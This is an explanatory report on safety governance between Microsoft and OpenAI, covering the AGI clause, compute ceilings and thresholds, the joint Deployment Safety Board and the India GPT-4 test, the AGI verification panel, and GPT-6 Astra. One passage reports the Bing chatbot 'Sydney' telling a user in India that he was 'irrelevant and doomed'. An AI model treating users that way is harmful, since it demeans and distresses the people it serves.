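# Safety governance at Microsoft after its 2025 agreement with OpenAI left it free to build AGI

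## How did Microsoft and OpenAI share control before October 2025?

Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have been partners in artificial intelligence since 2019. Microsoft provided money and computing power, and OpenAI provided frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Microsoft sold access to these models and built them into products such as Bing. For six years, a contract set out what each company could build, and a joint committee was responsible for reviewing OpenAI's strongest models before release. In October 2025 the companies rewrote the contract, and Microsoft became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) without OpenAI. That freedom raises a question of safety governance, meaning the rules and people that determine whether a model is safe enough to train or release.

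### Money for models

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that, unusually, capped investors' returns. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) puts its total investment since then at more than $13 billion.

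When OpenAI announced its 2019 deal with Microsoft, it said it needed a great deal of capital for computing. The obvious way to raise it was to build a product, but OpenAI said that would have changed its focus. It chose instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

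Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI was clear four years later, in the statement of AI safety policies that Microsoft prepared in October 2023 for the UK AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. Microsoft explained that OpenAI developed frontier models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that Microsoft then offered those models to customers and used them in its own applications. It advised the British government to read the two companies' answers together. Microsoft did train some models itself, including the small language models it calls Phi, but in the statement it described training "highly capable" models only as a future possibility.

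### The AGI clause

Under the "pre-AGI" condition, which came to be called the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As a nonprofit with a mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity, OpenAI could not easily promise AGI to one investor, so it licensed what came earlier.

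The charter's sentence is weak as a contract term because it has no test for "outperform" and no list of the work that counts. Nolan writes that before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early on the basis of one impressive model, which would have given OpenAI a way to end Microsoft's rights or bargain over them.

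The companies added a second definition of AGI in 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion. According to The Decoder, the contract called it "Sufficient AGI" and required OpenAI's board to determine that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors could claim under the cap on returns, even if it had not yet earned them. Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, which gave it a partial check that it did not have if the board simply declared AGI.

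How much profit that meant depends on whose share is counted. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the early investors' maximum profit came to about $100 billion, citing documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. The Decoder gives $92 billion for Microsoft in 2023 and adds that the amount has since risen. The figures are compatible if the larger one covers several investors. The contract's definition has never been published in full, so both figures come from news reports.

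Neither definition is based on how dangerous a model is. A model could give real help with a biological weapon long before it could earn anyone $100 billion, and the clause would not have affected its release. The clause affected safety indirectly. It gave OpenAI's nonprofit board a way to keep the most powerful systems from Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, and it gave Microsoft a strong reason to want its own models.

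### What Microsoft could not build

The same contract barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and from training a model above a certain size, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The companies defined the size limit in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number used in training is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.

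A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Under a fixed ceiling on operations, a developer can make the model larger only by training it on less text. As competitors spend more on each generation, that developer falls further behind, however good its researchers are. The level of Microsoft's ceiling is not public.

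Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI unit, confirmed that the restriction mattered, telling Goldman and Kahn, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." He was less direct about the ban itself. He said in the same interview that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence", and he later described the company as having been "set free", according to The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago*.

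The 2030 date comes from different sources. Business Insider, in a passage that Briefly quotes, attributes a ban "through 2030" to one person familiar with the matter. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a ban until 2030, also from unnamed sources, who may or may not include the same person. OpenAI confirmed the substance of the ban, but not the date, in its October 2025 announcement, which listed among the new terms that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". The ban is therefore about as certain as it can be without the contract, while its end date is well reported but only by anonymous sources.

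Suleyman began preparing for the end of the ban while it was still in force. For about a year before the announcement, his division had been working on what he called a "self-sufficiency effort", while Microsoft negotiated to keep its early access to OpenAI's best models. He told Business Insider that "Microsoft needs to be self-sufficient in AI", which he said required training frontier models at every scale with the company's own data and computing.

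The Executive Brief aptly calls the old arrangement "governance through contract". No American law limited the computing that Microsoft could use to train a model, but its contract with OpenAI did, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to enforce that limit. Such a limit lasts only as long as both parties find it worth keeping, and there is no sign that either of them set its level with safety in mind.

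### The Deployment Safety Board

While the ban held, the frontier models in Microsoft's products came from OpenAI, and the place where the two companies were to examine them together was the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's October 2023 statement is the fullest official description of it. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, ahead of any law or outside commitment that required them, because they expected to need a thorough review focused on safety and alignment before each major release. (Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend.)

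The board had to review any model that crossed capability thresholds the two companies had set together. The review came before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a further product. Teams from both companies prepared a file on the model, drawing on Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building such systems. They recorded how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Where they thought it appropriate, they included evaluations by third parties and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The board's remit also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what a new model can do. Microsoft wrote that several frontier models had gone through the process, including GPT-4.

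After the joint review with the model's developer, Microsoft alone reviewed the model inside a finished product, where engineers could add filters and other safeguards and measure their effect. A model could therefore go through both reviews before a Microsoft customer used it.

The statement gives much less detail about the board's power. Microsoft identified its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as the chairs of its own Responsible AI Council, but it did not name any member of the joint board or say how many seats each company had. It also did not publish the capability thresholds, or explain whether the board could forbid a release or what would happen if the Microsoft and OpenAI members disagreed. People who dealt with the board speak of its "approval", which suggests that a release was at least supposed to wait for the board's consent. It is less clear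 whether a refusal would have bound Microsoft, and the best evidence comes from a test in India.

### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, told The New York Times in June 2024 (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft never obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

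The chatbot does seem to have behaved strangely during the test. On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post after the new Bing had begun to unsettle journalists in the United States. Fortune could not verify the replies independently, though Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The post helps to date the test but does not show which model wrote the replies.

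Microsoft's account of the Indian tests has changed. In February 2023 the company said that they had used "earlier models", according to Semafor, which also criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the tests at the outset. In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, rejected Kokotajlo's claims. Shaw said that the tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a review and approval by "a predecessor to the safety board". Microsoft later reversed the denial and confirmed the GPT-4 test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The date of the reversal is unconfirmed. The article summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that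 Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

Further support came in May 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn away from its nonprofit origins. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, NeuronFeed reports. The deployment was also one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Part of the directors' complaint was that Altman had not told them Microsoft had run the test without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the Wall Street Journal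 reporter Keach Hagey.

None of this evidence is a document from the board. Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him, and both he and Campbell worked on OpenAI's side of the partnership. Still, their accounts agree with each other and with what the directors learned, and Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn its denial. Some version of GPT-4 probably reached the Indian public without the review that the two companies had designed for it. It is unknown how many people used it or whether the board would have objected. Even if the board would have approved the release, a review that one partner can skip without consequence is only advisory.

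OpenAI did not always respect the process either. According to Hagey's book, Altman told his directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition for the Musk trial that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had judged a new model exempt from the board's review (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

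These accounts come from people who had fallen out with Altman or the company. In June 2024, OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the broader criticism by saying the company was proud of its safety record. The accounts also contain a point in the board's favour, since if it approved only one enhancement out of three, it wasn't simply approving everything. But Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

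### Whether the board still meets

Shaw's reply of June 2024 appears to be the last public statement in which either company treats the board as a current body. Microsoft had written eight months earlier that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them, but Shaw said a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4. The companies may have renamed or reorganised the board between those dates, but neither has explained the difference.

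The 2026 testimony concerns events in 2022 and 2023, so it does not show whether the board still exists. Nolan's and The Decoder's reports on the October 2025 agreement do not mention the board among the terms that the companies kept or dropped. No announcement of its end has surfaced, nor has any evidence of a recent meeting. It may continue in private, or it may have lapsed when OpenAI and Microsoft built separate review processes. Outsiders therefore cannot count on it as a check on any model released today. It was also a body for OpenAI's models, and nothing in Microsoft's description gives it authority over a model that Microsoft trains alone and without OpenAI's technology.

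### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework does cover such models. In it, a developer sets out, before building a model, which abilities would make the model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if the tests find them. If a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer has committed in advance to apply certain safeguards or hold the model back. Deciding early is meant to keep the company from making this decision in the week of a product launch, when it has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, published an influential early example in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

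Microsoft had no equivalent at the time. When the British government asked companies about "responsible capability scaling", its term for the same idea, Microsoft referred to the policy OpenAI was then drafting and to the joint board's thresholds. Microsoft also supported government licensing for highly capable models, which would have put both companies under an outside regulator.

The push for Microsoft to write its own safety framework came from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty,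 but every signatory was to publish its own framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so Microsoft could no longer point to OpenAI's policy instead. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework that February, eight months before the new contract allowed it to pursue AGI on its own.

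## What did the October 2025 agreement allow Microsoft to build?

OpenAI and Microsoft announced their new agreement in a joint post on 28 October 2025. The agreement lifted the ban on Microsoft's AGI work, allowing it to pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties" (OpenAI, 2025). A third party could be one of OpenAI's rivals, and Nolan notes that Microsoft was already offering Anthropic's models in its office software.

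The size of this change depends on how broad the earlier ban was. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a ban on developing AGI with OpenAI's research, which would have left Microsoft free to try without it. The broader ban that Goldman and Kahn report fits better with Suleyman's remark that the company was now free. The difference probably mattered little in practice, because the old limit on computing power kept Microsoft from training a very large model with or without OpenAI's research.

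Nine days after the announcement, Suleyman formed the MAI Superintelligence Team to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on that path. By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the team. In an interview for Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), he described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

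None of the announced terms makes Microsoft's freedom to build AGI conditional on safety. Microsoft can start its own training run without OpenAI's consent, and the announced terms include no promise by Microsoft to test the resulting model for dangerous abilities.

### The compute thresholds

One term does restrict training. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI, the models are subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI gave no figure for these thresholds, saying only that they were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

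The companies did not explain what happens when a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article from The Verge, treats the thresholds as limits on computing, which is the natural reading given the ceiling in the old contract. But Microsoft might be allowed to exceed a threshold if it gets OpenAI's consent or makes an extra payment.

It is also unclear what the thresholds measure. "Size of systems" could mean the total number of operations used in training, as in the old ceiling, or the size of the computer. The total is roughly n × r × u × t, where n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the training time in seconds. If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% of full speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.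 Running them for 200 days doubles the total, although the computer is no bigger. A limit on the computer's size would therefore restrict Microsoft much less than a limit on total operations.

If the number is fixed, either kind of limit becomes tighter with time, because "today" meant October 2025. A limit that was no obstacle then could start to matter within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold was ten times the computing used for the leading models of that month, and that leading developers then quadrupled their computing every year. They would pass the threshold after about 20 months, in mid-2027.

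Even then, the threshold would limit computing power, not ability. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff in October 2026 that Microsoft had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. If that ratio held for larger models, a Microsoft model trained at the threshold would match an OpenAI model trained with four times as much computing power.

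The thresholds also apply only when Microsoft uses the IP "to develop AGI". *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the original 2019 contract, an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. Under that definition, AGI must outperform people at most work, but a model can be very large, and dangerous in one field, without anyone intending it to do that. Microsoft could argue that a model for coding or medicine was not an attempt at AGI, and OpenAI would have to dispute Microsoft's intentions.

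The thresholds stop applying once OpenAI declares AGI, whereas a limit meant for safety would become stricter as the technology became more powerful. The thresholds look more like protection for OpenAI's lead during the years when that lead is most valuable.

### Research IP and other IP

The agreement divides OpenAI's technology into research IP and everything else. OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft keeps its rights to these methods until the expert panel verifies AGI or 2030 ends, whichever comes first.

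Research IP does not include a model's architecture (the design of its network), its weights (the numbers it learns in training), inference code (which runs a finished model), fine-tuning code (which trains it further), or IP related to data centre hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. The deal does not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

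With the weights and the fine-tuning code, Microsoft can run an OpenAI model and adapt it to a new task. The development methods, such as techniques for choosing training data or keeping a long training run stable, would be more useful for building a successor. OpenAI therefore gave Microsoft the shortest rights to the material most useful to a competitor. Nolan points out that while those rights last, Microsoft can study OpenAI's training infrastructure and optimisation methods, then apply what it learns to its own AGI models.

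Journalists disagree about whether Microsoft can access the models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Nolan writes that Microsoft will not get the weights or core architectural details of models that count as "research". According to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, Microsoft can access even models meant only for use inside OpenAI. The Verge's reading fits OpenAI's announcement better, because the announcement lists "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of the research IP that Microsoft has rights to. But a legal right to use a model does not necessarily include a copy of its weights, and the companies have not described what OpenAI must hand over. Access to these models matters for safety because a laboratory's strongest models are often unreleased, so they may not have gone through a release review.

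The compute thresholds apply until OpenAI declares AGI, but the research rights continue until the panel verifies the declaration. Under the announced wording, Microsoft could use OpenAI's methods between those two events with no compute threshold. The full contract may close this gap.

Microsoft uses its rights. On its April 2026 earnings call, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate products and lower costs. Its examples were how Copilot searches for information in several steps and how its Researcher tool adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of a request. These product improvements don't show that Microsoft has trained a frontier model with OpenAI's methods.

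### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

In 2019 OpenAI licensed only pre-AGI technology to Microsoft. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which is the only place the word "safety" appears in the announcement.

The phrase could mean that Microsoft must add safeguards before using such a model. It could instead mean that OpenAI may build safeguards into the model before handing it over, or withhold the model until Microsoft has adequate ones. OpenAI did not define a guardrail, say who would judge whether one is appropriate, or describe what would happen if it were missing. The full contract may do all of this. Without the contract, the phrase shows little more than that the companies discussed safety conditions for post-AGI models.

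Enforcement would normally fall to the two companies, since outsiders generally cannot sue over a private contract unless it gives them rights. OpenAI could sue Microsoft or withhold a model, but Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and the two might prefer to settle privately. Public officials have some influence over OpenAI. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Nolan that his office had secured concessions from OpenAI under which "safety will be prioritized", in return for not opposing its restructuring in court. Bonta did not mention any concessions from Microsoft.

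The guardrails condition is vague, and it also covers only what OpenAI licenses to Microsoft. The agreement has no announced safety condition for AGI that Microsoft builds itself.

### A model built with OpenAI's methods and one built from scratch

Suppose Microsoft trains two models in 2027, before any AGI declaration, and hopes each will become AGI. It uses OpenAI's confidential methods for one and only its own research for the other. Both take the same number of operations to train and are equally good at helping a novice make a biological weapon.

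| Announced term | Model built with OpenAI's methods | Model built from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to pursue AGI | Applies | Applies |
| Compute thresholds | Apply until OpenAI declares AGI | Do not apply |
| Time limit on research rights | Panel verification or the end of 2030 | Irrelevant |
| "Appropriate safety guardrails" | Do not apply to Microsoft's own model | Do not apply |
| Duty to test for dangerous abilities | None | None |

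OpenAI might be able to object to the model that uses its methods, if the training run was large enough. It could not object to the other model under these terms, although the two are equally dangerous.

In practice, they would be hard to tell apart. An engineer who has studied OpenAI's methods would still know them when working on another project. Microsoft might also train a new model on answers written by an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation, and the companies have not said publicly whether that counts as using OpenAI's IP. Suleyman plans to train with Microsoft's own data and computing, but a developer can combine both with someone else's methods. To enforce the thresholds, OpenAI would need to know how Microsoft trained its models, and neither company has announced an audit or a duty to report.

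The thresholds give Microsoft a reason to avoid OpenAI's methods in its largest training runs. If Microsoft doesn't use those methods, the agreement places no announced limit on how much computing power it can use.

### Whether the thresholds outlasted April 2026

The thresholds were still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft confirming that the terms announced in October had not changed. The companies amended the agreement two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would no longer depend on technological progress. The announcement did not mention the compute thresholds, research IP or safety guardrails.

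Microsoft's reports to investors do not add details about the thresholds. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March mentions the October agreement in its accounting note on the company's stake in OpenAI. The note states that Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, but does not mention thresholds. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report from July, names the OpenAI partnership in its discussion of strategic risks, also without mentioning thresholds. It states that Microsoft's research and product development are "not materially dependent on any single license", but this covers the whole company, so it reveals little about how its AI researchers use OpenAI's work.

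No available source shows whether the thresholds survived. An amendment normally leaves the rest of a contract in place, so they probably did. But they were supposed to end when OpenAI declared AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, concludes that the "until AGI" condition on payments is gone, and Willison considers the whole AGI clause dead. If a declaration no longer has any effect under the contract, the thresholds may now have no end date, or the companies may have replaced or dropped them.

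### What oversight ended with the ban

The old ban delayed Microsoft's entry as a frontier developer, which had some value for safety even if nobody intended it. The computing ceiling covered Microsoft's models regardless of who had invented their methods. OpenAI's models were also supposed to go through the joint review, while a model that Microsoft trains alone may be reviewed only by Microsoft.

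But the ban never required Microsoft to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results or let a government inspect them. Below the ceiling, Microsoft could train and release a model without asking OpenAI. OpenAI's safety committee has no announced role in approving Microsoft's own models. Ending the ban therefore removed a delay and a possible second opinion, but no safety rule for Microsoft's own models, because the contract had never contained one.

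### The argument over a second developer

The main objection to Microsoft's new freedom is that it adds to the pressure to race. If several companies expect a huge reward for reaching AGI first, each has a reason to shorten its testing, since a rival may not wait. Each new competitor makes it more likely that one of them will do so. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* describes the agreement as the start of an "AGI arms race" more intense than before. Microsoft can afford to compete. It spent $30.9 billion on property and equipment in the first three months of 2026, up from $16.7 billion a year earlier, though that covers much more than AI training.

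Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI. But when Goldman and Kahn asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wanted faster development and less regulation, he said Sacks was "totally right, we should accelerate". He added that developers should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us". These positions are compatible only if the constraints are real, and the agreement with OpenAI does not impose them.

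The racing argument is weaker because Google, Anthropic and Meta were already building frontier models alongside OpenAI, so Microsoft joined an existing competition. It had also been helping to drive that competition for years by paying for OpenAI's models and putting them into its products.

Supporters of a second developer can reply that the old arrangement made Microsoft too dependent on one laboratory. A flaw in OpenAI's models could pass straight into Microsoft's products, and a crisis at OpenAI, such as Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, could affect them too. Microsoft warns investors that it has "limited ability to control or influence third parties" with which it has such arrangements. A company that trains its own model knows what data it used and can change the training if it finds a problem.

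This reply is right about dependence, but Microsoft could also reduce it by buying from several laboratories, as it has begun to do with Anthropic, without adding a new frontier developer. The stronger argument for Microsoft building its own models is that it would control them from the start of training, but that would make products safer only if Microsoft used that control to look for dangers and act on them.

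In September 2026 Suleyman said it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, including by disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). This could ease the pressure, because a company that knows how capable its rivals' models are has less reason to assume they are ahead and rush. But coordination works only if all the leading developers take part, and Microsoft's independence adds one more company that has to agree.

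## How was an AGI declaration to be verified, and what became of the panel?

Until October 2025, OpenAI could decide by itself that it had reached AGI. A new agreement that month required an "independent expert panel" to verify OpenAI's declaration before Microsoft lost its share of OpenAI's revenue. Six months later the companies amended the agreement, which left the panel with little or no purpose.

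### The procedure

The joint post that OpenAI published gives only an outline of the process:

1. OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. The announced terms do not oblige it to do so, and they give neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process.
2. The panel verifies the declaration or declines to.
3. If the panel verifies it, the revenue-sharing agreement ends. Microsoft also loses its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights have already run out at the end of 2030.

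Microsoft's exclusive rights were also to last only until AGI. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP, and only its Azure cloud could offer OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software. Microsoft and OpenAI did not say whether this exclusivity would end when OpenAI declared AGI or when the panel agreed. Microsoft's licence to the models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

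Microsoft could perhaps have kept collecting what OpenAI owed from earlier sales even after the panel verified AGI, because the companies wrote that payments would stretch "over a longer period of time".

### What the companies did not disclose

The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they gave no criteria and did not define AGI. The companies also did not announce what evidence OpenAI would have to provide, how long the panel could take, or whether the losing side could appeal.

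Microsoft reported the deal to the US securities regulator on 29 October 2025 and attached its joint post with OpenAI as an exhibit. The 2019 contract defines AGI, but it predates the panel by six years. In February 2026 the companies referred to a "contractual definition of AGI", so the panel would have had some definition to apply, which could have been the 2019 wording, the later profit test or something new.

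The missing rules could have decided the outcome. OpenAI would presumably have kept paying Microsoft while the panel deliberated, so having no deadline would have favoured Microsoft. If each company had picked half the members, the panel could have split evenly.

Other industries have learned to avoid this kind of uncertainty, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. Early bonds defined the disaster vaguely, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Issuers have since moved toward triggers anyone can measure, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often tie later payments to US Food and Drug Administration approval by a certain date. Microsoft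 and OpenAI kept a vague trigger and planned to appoint people to judge whether it had been met.

### What each company stood to gain

Microsoft was receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so verification would have cost it $20 of every $100 that OpenAI earned. If OpenAI kept that $20 as profit, Microsoft's share, based on its stake of about 27%, would have been $5.40. Microsoft would therefore have been $14.60 worse off, leaving aside tax and any rise in the value of its shares.

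OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to "add friction", as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts it. The October agreement lowered the stakes by letting Microsoft keep its licence after AGI, but a fifth of OpenAI's revenue was still a large sum for a company preparing to go public.

OpenAI also had a reason to wait before declaring AGI. If the panel had rejected a premature declaration, OpenAI could have lost the compute thresholds, which ended with the declaration, while still owing the payments. It would also have had to explain the rejection to investors.

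The two chief executives' public statements show how widely the panel's answers could have varied. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, The Decoder reports, and later that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed using 10% annual growth in the world economy as the measure instead. AGI had already arrived by Altman's standard but was probably many years away by Nadella's. Each standard suited the speaker's company financially, though that does not show that either man chose it for the money.

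### An arbiter for a contract

The panel's role was commercial: its decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI would have changed payments and licences. The companies announced no power for it to delay a release, require safeguards or inspect a model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI could have sold the same model to the same customers whatever the panel decided. The panel would not have reviewed a dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

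The agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, but the panel was to verify only OpenAI's declarations. If Microsoft had built a system that outperformed people at most work, no announced term would have required it to tell anyone or let the panel examine the system.

### From February to April 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that these deals did not change their own agreement. They said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, that the revenue share continued, and that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". They did not mention the panel by name or say whether they had appointed anyone to it.

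The process stayed in that form for two more months, until Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement on 27 April. The amendment removed most of the effects the panel's verdict could have had.

| What AGI would have changed under the October 2025 terms | What the companies announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments end | Payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" |
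| Microsoft's licence stops being exclusive | The licence is non-exclusive at once and runs through 2032 |
| Azure loses its exclusive right to offer the API | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
| Microsoft loses its rights to research methods, if before the end of 2030 | Not mentioned |

The April announcement does not contain the words "AGI" or "panel", so the conclusion that the AGI clause no longer applies is an inference, which commentators draw with varying confidence. Willison qualifies it with "as far as I can tell". Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls the phrase about technological progress "an apparent reference" to the clause. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, written for The Verge, states as fact that "there’s no independent panel" any more.

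Without the contract's text, the inference is about as strong as it can be for payments and exclusivity, since AGI could no longer affect either. It is weaker for research methods, because if the October wording on them survived, OpenAI could in principle still declare AGI and ask the panel to end Microsoft's access to them before 2031.

Both companies gave something up in April. *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032* (Lahiri, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that the October terms gave Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2032. If that is right, Microsoft accepted an earlier end date and a cap, and in return OpenAI could no longer end the payments by reaching AGI. Microsoft also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment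 partly approved what was already happening.

There is no public sign that the panel existed outside the contract. No known report names a member, describes a meeting or mentions a request from OpenAI to verify anything. The companies may have appointed people privately, but they had little reason to hurry because there was no declaration to examine.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI came closest to declaring AGI after the amendment, when it released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left others to decide whether Astra qualified.

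The newsletter Tech Trenches also quotes Brockman as saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". This is the closest OpenAI has come to confirming the end of the clause, and the remark includes no exception for research methods. But it is a second-hand quotation of a spoken answer, which is weaker evidence than a sentence in the contract.

If the October procedure had still applied and OpenAI had formally declared AGI, the panel would have had a hard case. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that Brockman did not specify a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. One of Astra's best-known results also depends heavily on how testers connect the model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, a model must explore unfamiliar environments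 and work out the goal without instructions. The panel would have had to decide which score counted and how much such a test reveals about a model's ability to do paid work. An expert interviewed by the Australian Computer Society thought there would probably never be a single test for AGI.

OpenAI has a test closer to the charter's definition, GDPval, which measures how well models do economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. Even a high score would not have proved that OpenAI had reached AGI, because GDPval scores single tasks, which fall well short of a job that someone holds for months. But a panel with the right to demand evidence could have asked for the result.

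Astra also shows that the AGI question was separate from the safety question. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests because of that risk, regardless of whether Astra was AGI.

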